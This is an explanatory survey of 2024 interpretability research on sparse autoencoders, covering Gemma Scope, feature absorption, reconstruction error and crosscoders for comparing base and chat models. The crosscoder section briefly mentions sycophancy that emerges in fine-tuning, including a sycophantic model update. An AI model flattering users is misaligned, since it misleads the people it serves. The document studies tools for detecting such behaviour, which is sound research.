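# Interpretability on the Alignment Forum, July to December 2024: Gemma Scope to Doubts About Sparse Autoencoders

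## Sparse autoencoders and the Gemma Scope release

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a neural network to try to work out how it computes its answers. In the second half of 2024, their discussion centred on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks a language model's internal numbers into parts that a person might recognise. They posted much of this work on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on keeping advanced AI systems in line with human intentions. Posts on the Forum also appear on LessWrong, an older and broader discussion site, but many LessWrong posts do not appear on the Forum.

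### From neurons to directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every point in the stack, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called its activation. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, has 42 layers, and an activation between two of them contains 3,584 numbers. Each layer has two parts: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately using simple units called neurons. Both parts take their input from the residual stream, a list of numbers carried from layer to layer, and add their results back to it.

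A researcher who already knows what property to look for in a model's activations, such as whether a text is in French or English, can train a linear probe. They collect activations from texts in both languages, label them, and fit a classifier that compares a weighted sum of each activation's numbers with a cutoff. The weights also form a vector, so a successful probe identifies a direction in activation space along which the property varies. But a probe detects only the property in its labels, so someone worried about unexpected behaviour would rather have an inventory of everything the model represents, without having to guess the entries beforehand.

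Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) recounts that early researchers hoped each neuron would match one feature (a concept or variable that the model itself represents), but found that neurons respond to many unrelated things. The best-known case is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The problem seemed worse in language models. When Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of a possible 14, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, as Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

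The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, measuring the activation along each arrow gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two, and setting negative values to zero recovers the answer. If two features are present at strength 1, each measures only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well only if few features are present at a time, which seems to be roughly true of language. A question about Einstein may involve relativity and an omelette recipe involves eggs, but few texts involve both. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, with room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers therefore looked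 for directions instead of neurons, relying on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent features as directions in activation space.

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this premise and argued that the field had misread its early examples. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A month after the essay, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts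 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into a much longer list f that is almost entirely zeros, and then rebuilds x from it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper on Google DeepMind's SAEs, write the first step, the encoder, as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

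W_enc is a grid of learned weights with one row for each of M latents, the entries of the SAE's dictionary, and M is far larger than n. Multiplying x by a row gives one number, b_enc shifts that number up or down, and the function σ sets it to zero unless it is large enough. Whatever survives is the strength of that latent on this token. The decoder then computes an approximation of the original activation:

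x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and b_dec is a fixed offset. Suppose only latents 12, 407 and 9,000 are active, with strengths 2.0, 0.8 and 0.5. Then x̂ is 2.0 times the direction of latent 12, plus 0.8 times that of latent 407, plus 0.5 times that of latent 9,000, plus the offset. The SAE thus approximates thousands of numbers with three latents that a person can look up.

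Training adjusts all these weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of non-zero entries of f multiplied by a constant λ. The average of that number over many tokens is called L0 and is the usual measure of sparsity. The two terms conflict. With λ at zero, an SAE can use thousands of latents on every token and copy x almost perfectly while explaining nothing, whereas with a very large λ it uses only a handful and copies x badly. No single value of λ is correct, so developers usually train several SAEs at different settings.

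Researchers don't specify in advance what an SAE's latents should mean. They interpret a latent afterwards by collecting the passages on which it is active and looking for what they share. Google DeepMind shows a latent that is active on "hot" in "hot cakes", "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and interprets it as being about idioms. This doesn't establish that the language model itself has a feature for idioms, so Lieberum and colleagues distinguish between "latent" and "feature", which earlier papers had not done.

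The Gemma Scope SAEs differ from older ones in the function σ. Early SAEs used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero, with a separate threshold learned for each latent. At a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.3 becomes 0 and an input of 0.8 stays 0.8, whereas ReLU keeps both. The 0.3 may be only interference from a feature with an overlapping direction, so it is worth removing. A ReLU SAE can also remove it by learning a bias of −0.5, but this reduces the 0.8 to 0.3, so the SAE understates a feature that is present.

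Early SAEs had a related problem in the loss. They penalised the sum of the latents' strengths (the L1 penalty) instead of the number of active latents, which pushes every strength towards zero. Penalising the number avoids this, but a count changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The threshold in JumpReLU has the same problem. The team got around both with straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate slope in a narrow band around the threshold. JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, while a rival design, TopK, keeps the K strongest on every token, so a comma gets as many as a dense technical term.

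*JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reported that JumpReLU SAEs were only slightly better at reconstruction than TopK SAEs and the team's earlier Gated SAEs at a given sparsity. Human raters saw little difference between the three in how interpretable the latents were.

### What Gemma Scope contains

That post went up on 19 July 2024 and invited researchers to apply for early access to SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind announced the full release, Gemma Scope, on 31 July and published the technical paper on 9 August.

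Gemma Scope includes SAEs for three sites in every layer of the two smaller models: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP adds its output. It covers much less of the 27B model and of the instruction-tuned (chat) version of the 9B model.

| Model | Layers | Sites | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | all three | 16,384 and 65,536 |
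| Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | all three | 16,384 and 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, range of widths | one middle layer each | residual stream | six widths from 16,384 to 524,288 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, widest SAEs | three each | residual stream | about 1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | three | residual stream | 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | three | residual stream | 16,384 and 131,072 |

The team counts more than 400 SAEs in the main release, and two widths at three sites in 68 layers already make 408. Most come in several versions with different sparsity, which brings the total to over 2,000. The 400 or so SAEs have more than 30 million latents, but Lieberum and colleagues point out that many of these overlap, so the number of distinct features is smaller. SAEs at neighbouring layers take much the same residual stream as input and presumably learn many of the same features.

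The team trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens and the widest on 16 billion. It first ran the language models over the text and saved the activations, about 20 pebibytes, because storing them was at least ten times cheaper than generating them again for each training run. Google DeepMind compares the volume to a million copies of English Wikipedia. The whole project used over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

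### How well the SAEs reconstruct activations

Lieberum and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways. The first is added loss. They replace the activation x at one site with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers, and record how much the model's next-token prediction loss increases. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1, for example, the probability the model gives to the correct next token has fallen by about 10% on average. The second is the fraction of variance unexplained, which compares the reconstructions with the original activations without running the rest of the model. It is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than the average.

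SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs left roughly the same fraction of variance unexplained, but those on the residual stream consistently added more loss. The Gemma Scope paper conjectures that this is because the residual stream is the bottleneck through which earlier layers affect later ones, so a small error there harms everything downstream. A single MLP adds only a little to the stream, so even a larger relative error in its output hardly matters. An SAE that leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained may therefore be harmless on an MLP output but significantly increase the loss on the residual stream.

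Wider SAEs did better than narrow ones at the same sparsity. Some of that improvement may be less useful than it looks because of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows. The extra capacity therefore does not always go to features that the smaller SAE had missed. Among the text collections tested, added loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems. It was highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection, probably because the training text was mostly English.

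The team also applied SAEs trained on the base 9B model to its chat version, testing them on conversations. These SAEs increased the chat model's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on that model did, though the transfer looked weaker when measured by unexplained variance. The team speculates that fine-tuning for chat may mostly change how strongly a model uses its existing features, and add some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

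These numbers don't show whether the latents correspond to anything the model uses. An SAE could score well on both measures even if nobody could make sense of its latents, and the paper acknowledges that there was "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for an SAE or its latents.

### What outsiders could do with it

Before Gemma Scope, a researcher without an industrial computing budget could either train SAEs on very small models or read papers about larger ones. Those papers mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, and several prominent ones studied proprietary models that outsiders could not access. Anyone could afford to make probes and steering vectors (directions added to an activation to change the model's behaviour), but not a full set of SAEs.

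Gemma Scope let researchers download SAEs for every layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, under a licence that permits reuse, or browse latents in a demo on the website Neuronpedia without writing code. Full coverage made it practical to follow a feature from layer to layer, or to trace a circuit (the chain of latents through which a model arrives at an answer) across attention and MLP blocks. The release also made it much easier to test SAEs themselves. The paper lists open problems for other researchers, including whether SAEs recover a model's "true" concepts and whether they help against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) when compared with fair baselines.

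Researchers started using Gemma Scope fairly quickly. LessWrong's index of posts, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, includes an October 2024 study of what determines when Gemma 2 ends a list, and a January 2025 search for circuits in the 9B model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) credits the first release with enabling research on hallucination, on extracting secrets from a model, and on training safer models.

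### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 came out on 19 December 2025 and covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 at all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first release. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had by then deprioritised basic research on SAEs, but still hoped the tools would be useful to others. For most purposes, the post recommends SAEs with about 262,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active on a typical token.

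*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on computation than the 2024 release did. An SAE on an MLP's output describes what the MLP produced, whereas a transcoder learns to predict that output from the MLP's input through a sparse list of latents, so it describes the step from input to output. The 2024 release included transcoders only for the 2B model, and they added more loss than the corresponding SAEs. The new suite has transcoders for every layer, including versions with a skip connection, which is a linear map from input to output. The skip connection improved reconstruction, since the latents only have to model the non-linear part. The suite also includes crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for four layers of a model, to capture features that spread over several layers. For the two smallest models, it adds cross-layer transcoders, which imitate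 the MLPs of all layers together and gave sparser circuit diagrams than single-layer transcoders did.

In training, the old penalty pushed the number of active latents down without limit, while the new one pulls it towards a target L* by adding λ(2/L*)(‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)² to the loss. With a target of 50, a token with 40 or 60 active latents adds 4λ to the loss, and a token with exactly 50 adds nothing. A second penalty applies to latents that are active too often, which had appeared in the first release. Its stronger form eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The team also adopted Matryoshka training, in which nested portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation on their own. This method is known to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one has taken over its role, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026)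 explains.

The last change was in how the team trained SAEs for chat models. In 2024 it had trained its few chat SAEs on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. For Gemma 3 it started with the base model's SAEs and fine-tuned them on the chat models' own responses to users' prompts. The 2025 paper repeats, word for word, the first paper's statement that there is no agreed metric for SAE quality.

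## What sparse autoencoders miss: feature absorption and unexplained error

Researchers have no agreed measure of SAE quality, but they can still test an SAE on a property for which they know every correct answer. In *A is for Absorption* (September 2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used spelling, searching the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B for latents that detect a word's first letter. They found plenty, but many of these latents failed to activate on some words that start with their letter, for no apparent reason.

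### The first-letter test

A language model receives "dog" as a single token rather than as letters, yet Gemma 2 2B can usually give a word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues prompted it with a few solved examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. Because a token's spelling is known, they had a correct label for every token they tested. There are no such labels for a concept like deception, so when a latent doesn't activate, it may have missed a case or there may have been none.

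For each letter, the team trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. They compared the probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the others. The team scored both by F1, which combines precision (the share of a detector's alarms that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it catches) and is 1 for a perfect detector. No SAE matched the probes. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

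Chanin and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare a latent with a classifier trained to detect first letters, even though the latent was not. They chose latents that appear to detect first letters, and they say an interpretable latent should do what it appears to do.

One example is latent 6510 in a layer 3 SAE, which looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It activates on "snake", "soggy" and "steam" but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 means parallel, 0 perpendicular), compared with 0.52 for latent 6510. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 normally would, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's "starts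 with S" direction.

When the researchers removed latent 1085, the "short" latent, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. The effect disappeared when they removed only what was left of the latent after subtracting the probe's direction. The model was therefore using the latent's "starts with S" component, a phenomenon the team named feature absorption.

Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting. In one example of splitting, a layer 0 SAE has separate latents for words starting with uppercase and lowercase L. This is harmless because both latents are easy to recognise and together they cover the letter. An absorbed latent detects words starting with L, but with exceptions that nobody would guess.

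To avoid mistaking splitting for absorption, the team first worked out how many latents each letter's feature was split across. It trained probes on the best latent, then the best two, and so on, accepting an extra latent if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. It then collected the tokens on which none of these latents activated but the linear probe was correct, and estimated how much each remaining latent contributed to the model's answer. A token counted as absorbed if the most influential latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect on the model's raw output scores was at least 1.0 larger than the second most influential latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

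Averaged over letters, the absorption rate ranged from near zero in some SAEs to about a third in the worst. It was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, with no obvious pattern across layers. These rates are probably underestimates, because the rule doesn't count cases where several latents absorb a feature together or where the main latent is only weakly active. The rule also doesn't work after layer 17, because by then attention heads have copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing a latent at the original word changes little.

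### Why sparsity produces absorption

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a vector p and "is the word short" as a vector c, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The word "short" always starts with S, so c never appears without p. The activation is then p on "snake" and p + c on "short". Two different pairs of latents can reconstruct both:

| | Encoders | Decoders | Strengths on "snake" | Strengths on "short" |
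|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | p and c | p and c | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorption | p − c and c | p and p + c | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

In the second row, the first latent's strength on "short" is (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0. The second latent has strength 1 and supplies p + c by itself. Both pairs reconstruct both words perfectly, but the absorbing pair needs one active latent on "short" instead of two, which lowers the loss by λ each time the word appears. The penalty therefore favors a "starts with S" latent that is inactive on "short". Because both reconstructions are perfect, neither added loss nor unexplained variance can reveal the problem.

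In a later version of *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues prove that training can reach this solution gradually. They use encoders p − δc and c with decoders p and c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Every value of δ gives perfect reconstruction. If both features are present with probability q, and p alone with probability r, the latents' strengths add up to q(2 − δ) + r on average. The older L1 penalty is proportional to that sum, so each small increase in δ lowers the loss, and gradient descent can move steadily toward full absorption. In the 2024 draft, they only suspected that sparsity was responsible, but in the NeurIPS conference version they say they show it.

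The same team had supported the explanation with artificial data in an October 2024 LessWrong post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. They built activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of them. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could appear only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not activate if feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 had a direction that combined both features. That latent activated at a strength of 1.42, about the √2 needed to reach p + c along a direction of length 1. This incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two latents at strength 1.

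Features in real models are less regular, so the team also varied the strength of feature 0. Its latent then activated weakly, at 0.20, when both features had strength 1.0, and not at all when feature 0 dropped to 0.75. The post calls this partial absorption. A milder form appeared even when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, and it became full absorption when the team quadrupled the sparsity penalty.

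Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect a concept. Someone who reads only the passages where the latent is active won't see the ones it misses. A "deception" latent might not activate on a common kind of deception that has its own latent. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a July collection of informal research notes, had already pointed out that it is easier to check whether a concept is present when a latent is active than whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. The toy-model post adds that concepts normally overlap; for example, dogs are animals and 3 is a number.

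The post also proposed forcing each latent to use the same direction for its encoder and decoder, since absorption requires a latent whose encoder is p − c and whose decoder is p. This eliminated absorption in the toy models but made reconstruction somewhat worse when features overlapped. According to a follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, SAEs with this constraint trained on Gemma 2 2B still appeared to show absorption or something like it.

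### Latents that combine several features

Sparsity can also favour merging features that have no logical connection. Lewis Smith, who co-wrote the Gemma Scope paper, gave the example of a model with three directions for colours and three for shapes. An SAE with six matching latents needs two of them to represent a red triangle, while an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The second SAE is sparser, but its latents don't match the six features that the model uses.

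Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real SAE in their August 2024 Alignment Forum post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 small SAE from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Einstein broke down into entries for science, prominent figures, astronomy, German words, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

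The parts could also be useful separately. When the team replaced GPT-2's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent, all of Tokyo's attributes changed to those of Paris. By combining entries from the meta-SAE, the team could change Tokyo's language to French and its currency to the euro while keeping its location in Japan. This was an informal test on three cities, and the team did not claim that the new entries are the model's true building blocks. SAEs with small dictionaries gave similar breakdowns.

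*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and Bussmann, 2025) combined meta-SAEs with stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Stitching showed that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, and meta-SAEs showed that latents can be divided further. Choosing a better dictionary size therefore seems unlikely to produce a unique list of everything the model represents.

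### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, December 2024) modifies the training loss to discourage absorption. Its SAE for layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has 36,864 latents, but the first 2,304, 4,608, 9,216 and 18,432 must each also reconstruct the activation on their own. Training minimises the sum of the five errors. The smallest dictionary has no room for a latent for every common word. If its "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", no other latent in that dictionary supplies the "starts with S" direction p, and the error rises. Later latents can then add only c, the direction specific to "short". Noa Nabeshima had independently published the same idea, under the same name, a week earlier.

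On the first-letter test, the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate stayed around 0.03 at every size, while ordinary SAEs reached about 0.29 at the larger sizes. Its first-letter latents also rarely split. Meta-SAEs explained less of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's directions than in those of ordinary SAEs, which suggests that its latents share fewer components. The Matryoshka SAE was also better at isolating one concept without affecting others.

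The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations less accurately, which makes sense if absorption is an easy way to be sparse. But at the largest sizes, Gemma's next-token loss was about the same with either type of SAE. Tests that classify text using a few latents gave mixed results, and automated interpretability scores were between 0.84 and 0.88 for all the SAEs, with the later Matryoshka latents scoring slightly lower. The team trained only one Matryoshka SAE, so the small differences may be noise, though the gap in absorption is hard to dismiss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues combined the two projects in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

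*Broken Latents* argues that Matryoshka SAEs have their own weakness, because the small dictionary they rely on to learn general features won't learn them cleanly. Suppose an SAE has a latent for a general feature p but none to spare for another feature c, which accompanies p 20% of the time. If the latent decodes to p, the average squared error is 0.20. If it decodes to p + 0.2c, the error is 0.04 on the tokens without c and 0.64 on the others, or 0.16 on average. The SAE therefore lowers its error by mixing a little of c into the general latent.

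*Feature Hedging* (2025) names this effect, finds that it is worse in narrower SAEs, and proposes an improved Matryoshka design. It also suggests that hedging may be a core reason why SAEs keep performing worse than supervised methods. Together with Chanin's results, this means that no width avoids both problems, because widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption.

Researchers were still working on absorption in 2026. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the first-letter test and extends it to families of concepts, which matters because the original evidence was all about spelling. It checks whether a single latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction, instead of removing latents. Chanin and colleagues had suggested this kind of check because it also works in late layers.

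Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" differently, to mean the collapse of specific concepts such as apple, banana and pear into one shared "fruit" direction. Suppose k of these concepts are present, and each is the sum of the shared direction and its own component of size α. Separate latents add a sparsity penalty of kλ and leave no error. One shared latent adds a penalty of only λ but leaves a squared error of kα². The shared latent therefore gives a lower total loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). In all 30 artificial settings they tested, this formula predicted the switch to within 15%.

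### Two meanings of dark matter

Even an SAE without absorption would leave part of each activation unexplained. Two groups used the term "dark matter" for what SAEs miss, but meant different things by it.

In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Chris Olah used the term "dark matter" for features that nobody has found yet. Anthropic had extracted 13 million features from a version of Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. That suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Most would be so rare that sparse autoencoders might never find them without a far more efficient method.

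In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) use "dark matter" to mean the error, the difference between an activation and its reconstruction. A feature for one coffee shop hardly affects their measurements because it is absent from nearly every token, while a small error on every token affects them a lot, even if it corresponds to no feature.

Earlier in 2024, Wes Gurnee had argued on the Alignment Forum that SAE reconstruction errors were "pathological", because replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. But a random direction may have little to do with anything the model uses, which makes it a weak baseline. Two follow-ups on LessWrong, one by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel and one in September by Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, instead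 moved activations along the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues report that the effect disappeared with this baseline. SAE errors still harm predictions, but apparently no more than other realistic changes of the same size.

### What the errors consist of

Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error linear regressions could predict from the original activation. They tested SAEs from Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on about 247,000 activations, fitting the regressions on 150,000 and testing them on the rest. Their paper first appeared in October 2024, but the ranges below come from a 2025 revision, and the Llama experiments were probably added later.

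The regressions explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. We would expect this if the errors consisted largely of missing features. Suppose an SAE lacks two features with perpendicular directions a and b, which have strengths 2 and 3 when present. The squared error is 4 if only a is present, 9 if only b is, and 13 if both are. In each case, it equals twice the activation's component along a plus three times its component along b, so a linear probe can predict it perfectly.

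Predicting the error vector itself was harder. The regressions explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, and less for wider SAEs. This also fits the idea of missing features, since a wider SAE has learned more of them and leaves fewer in the error.

The paper uses "nonlinear error" for the part of the error that the regression could not predict. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this error remained a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as the SAEs got wider at a fixed L0. At several other layers it seemed to fall somewhat, though the team had too few SAEs there to be sure. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error but made the SAEs less sparse.

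If the middle-layer pattern continues, wider dictionaries will keep finding missing features but will never reconstruct activations completely at a given sparsity. This is an extrapolation from existing SAEs, but it agrees with an earlier finding by OpenAI researchers that SAE error levels off above zero as width grows. Both the predictable and the nonlinear parts of the leftover error increased Gemma's next-token loss roughly in proportion to their size.

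The nonlinear part of the error seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part, though the measured differences are modest. The team trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

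Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE introduces much of the nonlinear error by slightly misjudging the features it has learned. To test this, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, so that they knew every feature. They then added noise in different places. Noise added to the SAE's output showed up mainly as nonlinear error, with a correlation of 0.90. But the method failed when they built activations from random vectors, so the result depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations.

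Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the active latents in each activation, while keeping the same decoders, cut total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the model helped more, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20, but at most about 10% of the total error.

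## Crosscoders: comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Even if no SAE can list everything a model represents, a safety audit might not need a full list. Companies first train a base model to predict text, then use far less computing power to fine-tune it into a chat assistant. Problems such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) often emerge during fine-tuning. An auditor could therefore study only what fine-tuning changed, as a programmer reviews the edited lines of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea, known as model diffing, to an OpenAI team in 2018. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) suggests that model diffing might have caught the "absurdly sycophantic" model update that OpenAI released.

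The obvious method is to train one SAE on each model and compare the dictionaries, but a latent that appears only in the chat model's SAE may be there because of fine-tuning or by chance. SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same model can produce different dictionaries. EleutherAI, an open research group, trained pairs of SAEs on one layer of a small model, with the same data in the same order, and matched their latents as closely as possible. Only some latents had a close counterpart.

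### Reusing the base model's SAE

Using a single SAE for both models avoids the matching problem, if it works on both. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (July 2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle-layer residual streams of base and chat models, then tested each on the other model. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the chat model's own SAE raised the next-token loss from 1.70 to 1.78, and the base model's SAE raised it to 1.80. The base SAE also needed more active latents (126 per token against 101) and explained less of the variance (61% against 69%). The chat SAE transferred less well to the base model, where loss rose from 1.51 to 1.63 with the base SAE and to 1.79 with the chat SAE.

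These figures exclude unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the marker that opens a text. The swapped SAEs reconstructed these activations very badly. Fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations solved this, compared with 800 million to train a new SAE. The swap failed completely on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during fine-tuning.

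In September, a course project posted on LessWrong, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested more specialised models. On a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, the base SAE added 0.16 to the loss, compared with 0.15 on the base model. On a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python, it added 4.21, compared with 0.51. The activations of the two Mistral models had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and those of the two Gemma models only 0.67. Measuring this similarity might therefore be a quick way to predict whether an SAE will transfer, though two pairs of models are too few to be confident.

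If an SAE trained on the base model also works on the chat model, as Gemma Scope's SAEs did too, fine-tuning has probably left most of the model's representations in place, so there are fewer differences for model diffing to find. But a base-model SAE has no latent for a feature that fine-tuning creates.

### How a crosscoder works

Anthropic's crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced on 25 October 2024, learns one dictionary from both models at once. Both models read the same text, and for each token the crosscoder takes an activation from the same layer of each. A single encoder combines the two activations into one list of latent strengths:

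f = ReLU(W_base a_base + W_chat a_chat + b)

Each model then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activation from the shared list:

â_base = D_base f + c_base

â_chat = D_chat f + c_chat

Latent 407, say, has one strength on each token but two directions, one in each model. Nobody has to match dictionaries afterwards, because latent 407 is the same latent in both. Training minimises

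L = ‖a_base − â_base‖² + ‖a_chat − â_chat‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢ_base‖ + ‖dᵢ_chat‖)

where dᵢ_base and dᵢ_chat are the two decoder directions of latent i. The last term is an L1 sparsity penalty that weights each latent's strength by the sum of its decoder lengths.

Adding the lengths encourages latents that belong to one model only, because it penalizes even small lengths noticeably. Suppose a latent has length 1 in the chat model. Increasing its length in the base model from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(1² + 0.1²), the increase would be only 0.005.

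To compare the two models, researchers divide the length of a latent's decoder vector for the chat model by the sum of its decoder vector lengths for the chat and base models. If the lengths are 0.9 for the chat model and 0.1 for the base model, the result is 0.9, so the latent belongs mostly to the chat model. Equal lengths give 0.5, which indicates a shared latent, and a value near 0 indicates a latent that belongs to the base model.

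Lindsey and colleagues also tried the cross-layer form that Gemma Scope 2 later adopted. On an 18-layer model, it avoided relearning the same feature at every layer but needed about twice as much compute as separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Anthropic trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The length ratios fell into three clear groups. Most latents were shared, and between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model. Some of the base model's exclusive latents represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, including dialogues with a smartphone assistant.

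Nearly all shared latents had similar directions in both models. For a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or opposed, and the team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

Lindsey and colleagues asked readers to treat the note like results presented at a lab meeting. They had picked their examples by hand and could not immediately interpret most of the latents exclusive to one model. This was a serious weakness, since those latents were supposed to show how the two models differed.

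### The Gemma 2 replication

Days later, Connor Kissane and colleagues published *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, along with a crosscoder that anyone could download. The crosscoder has 16,384 latents and compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the input to layer 14. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat conversations.

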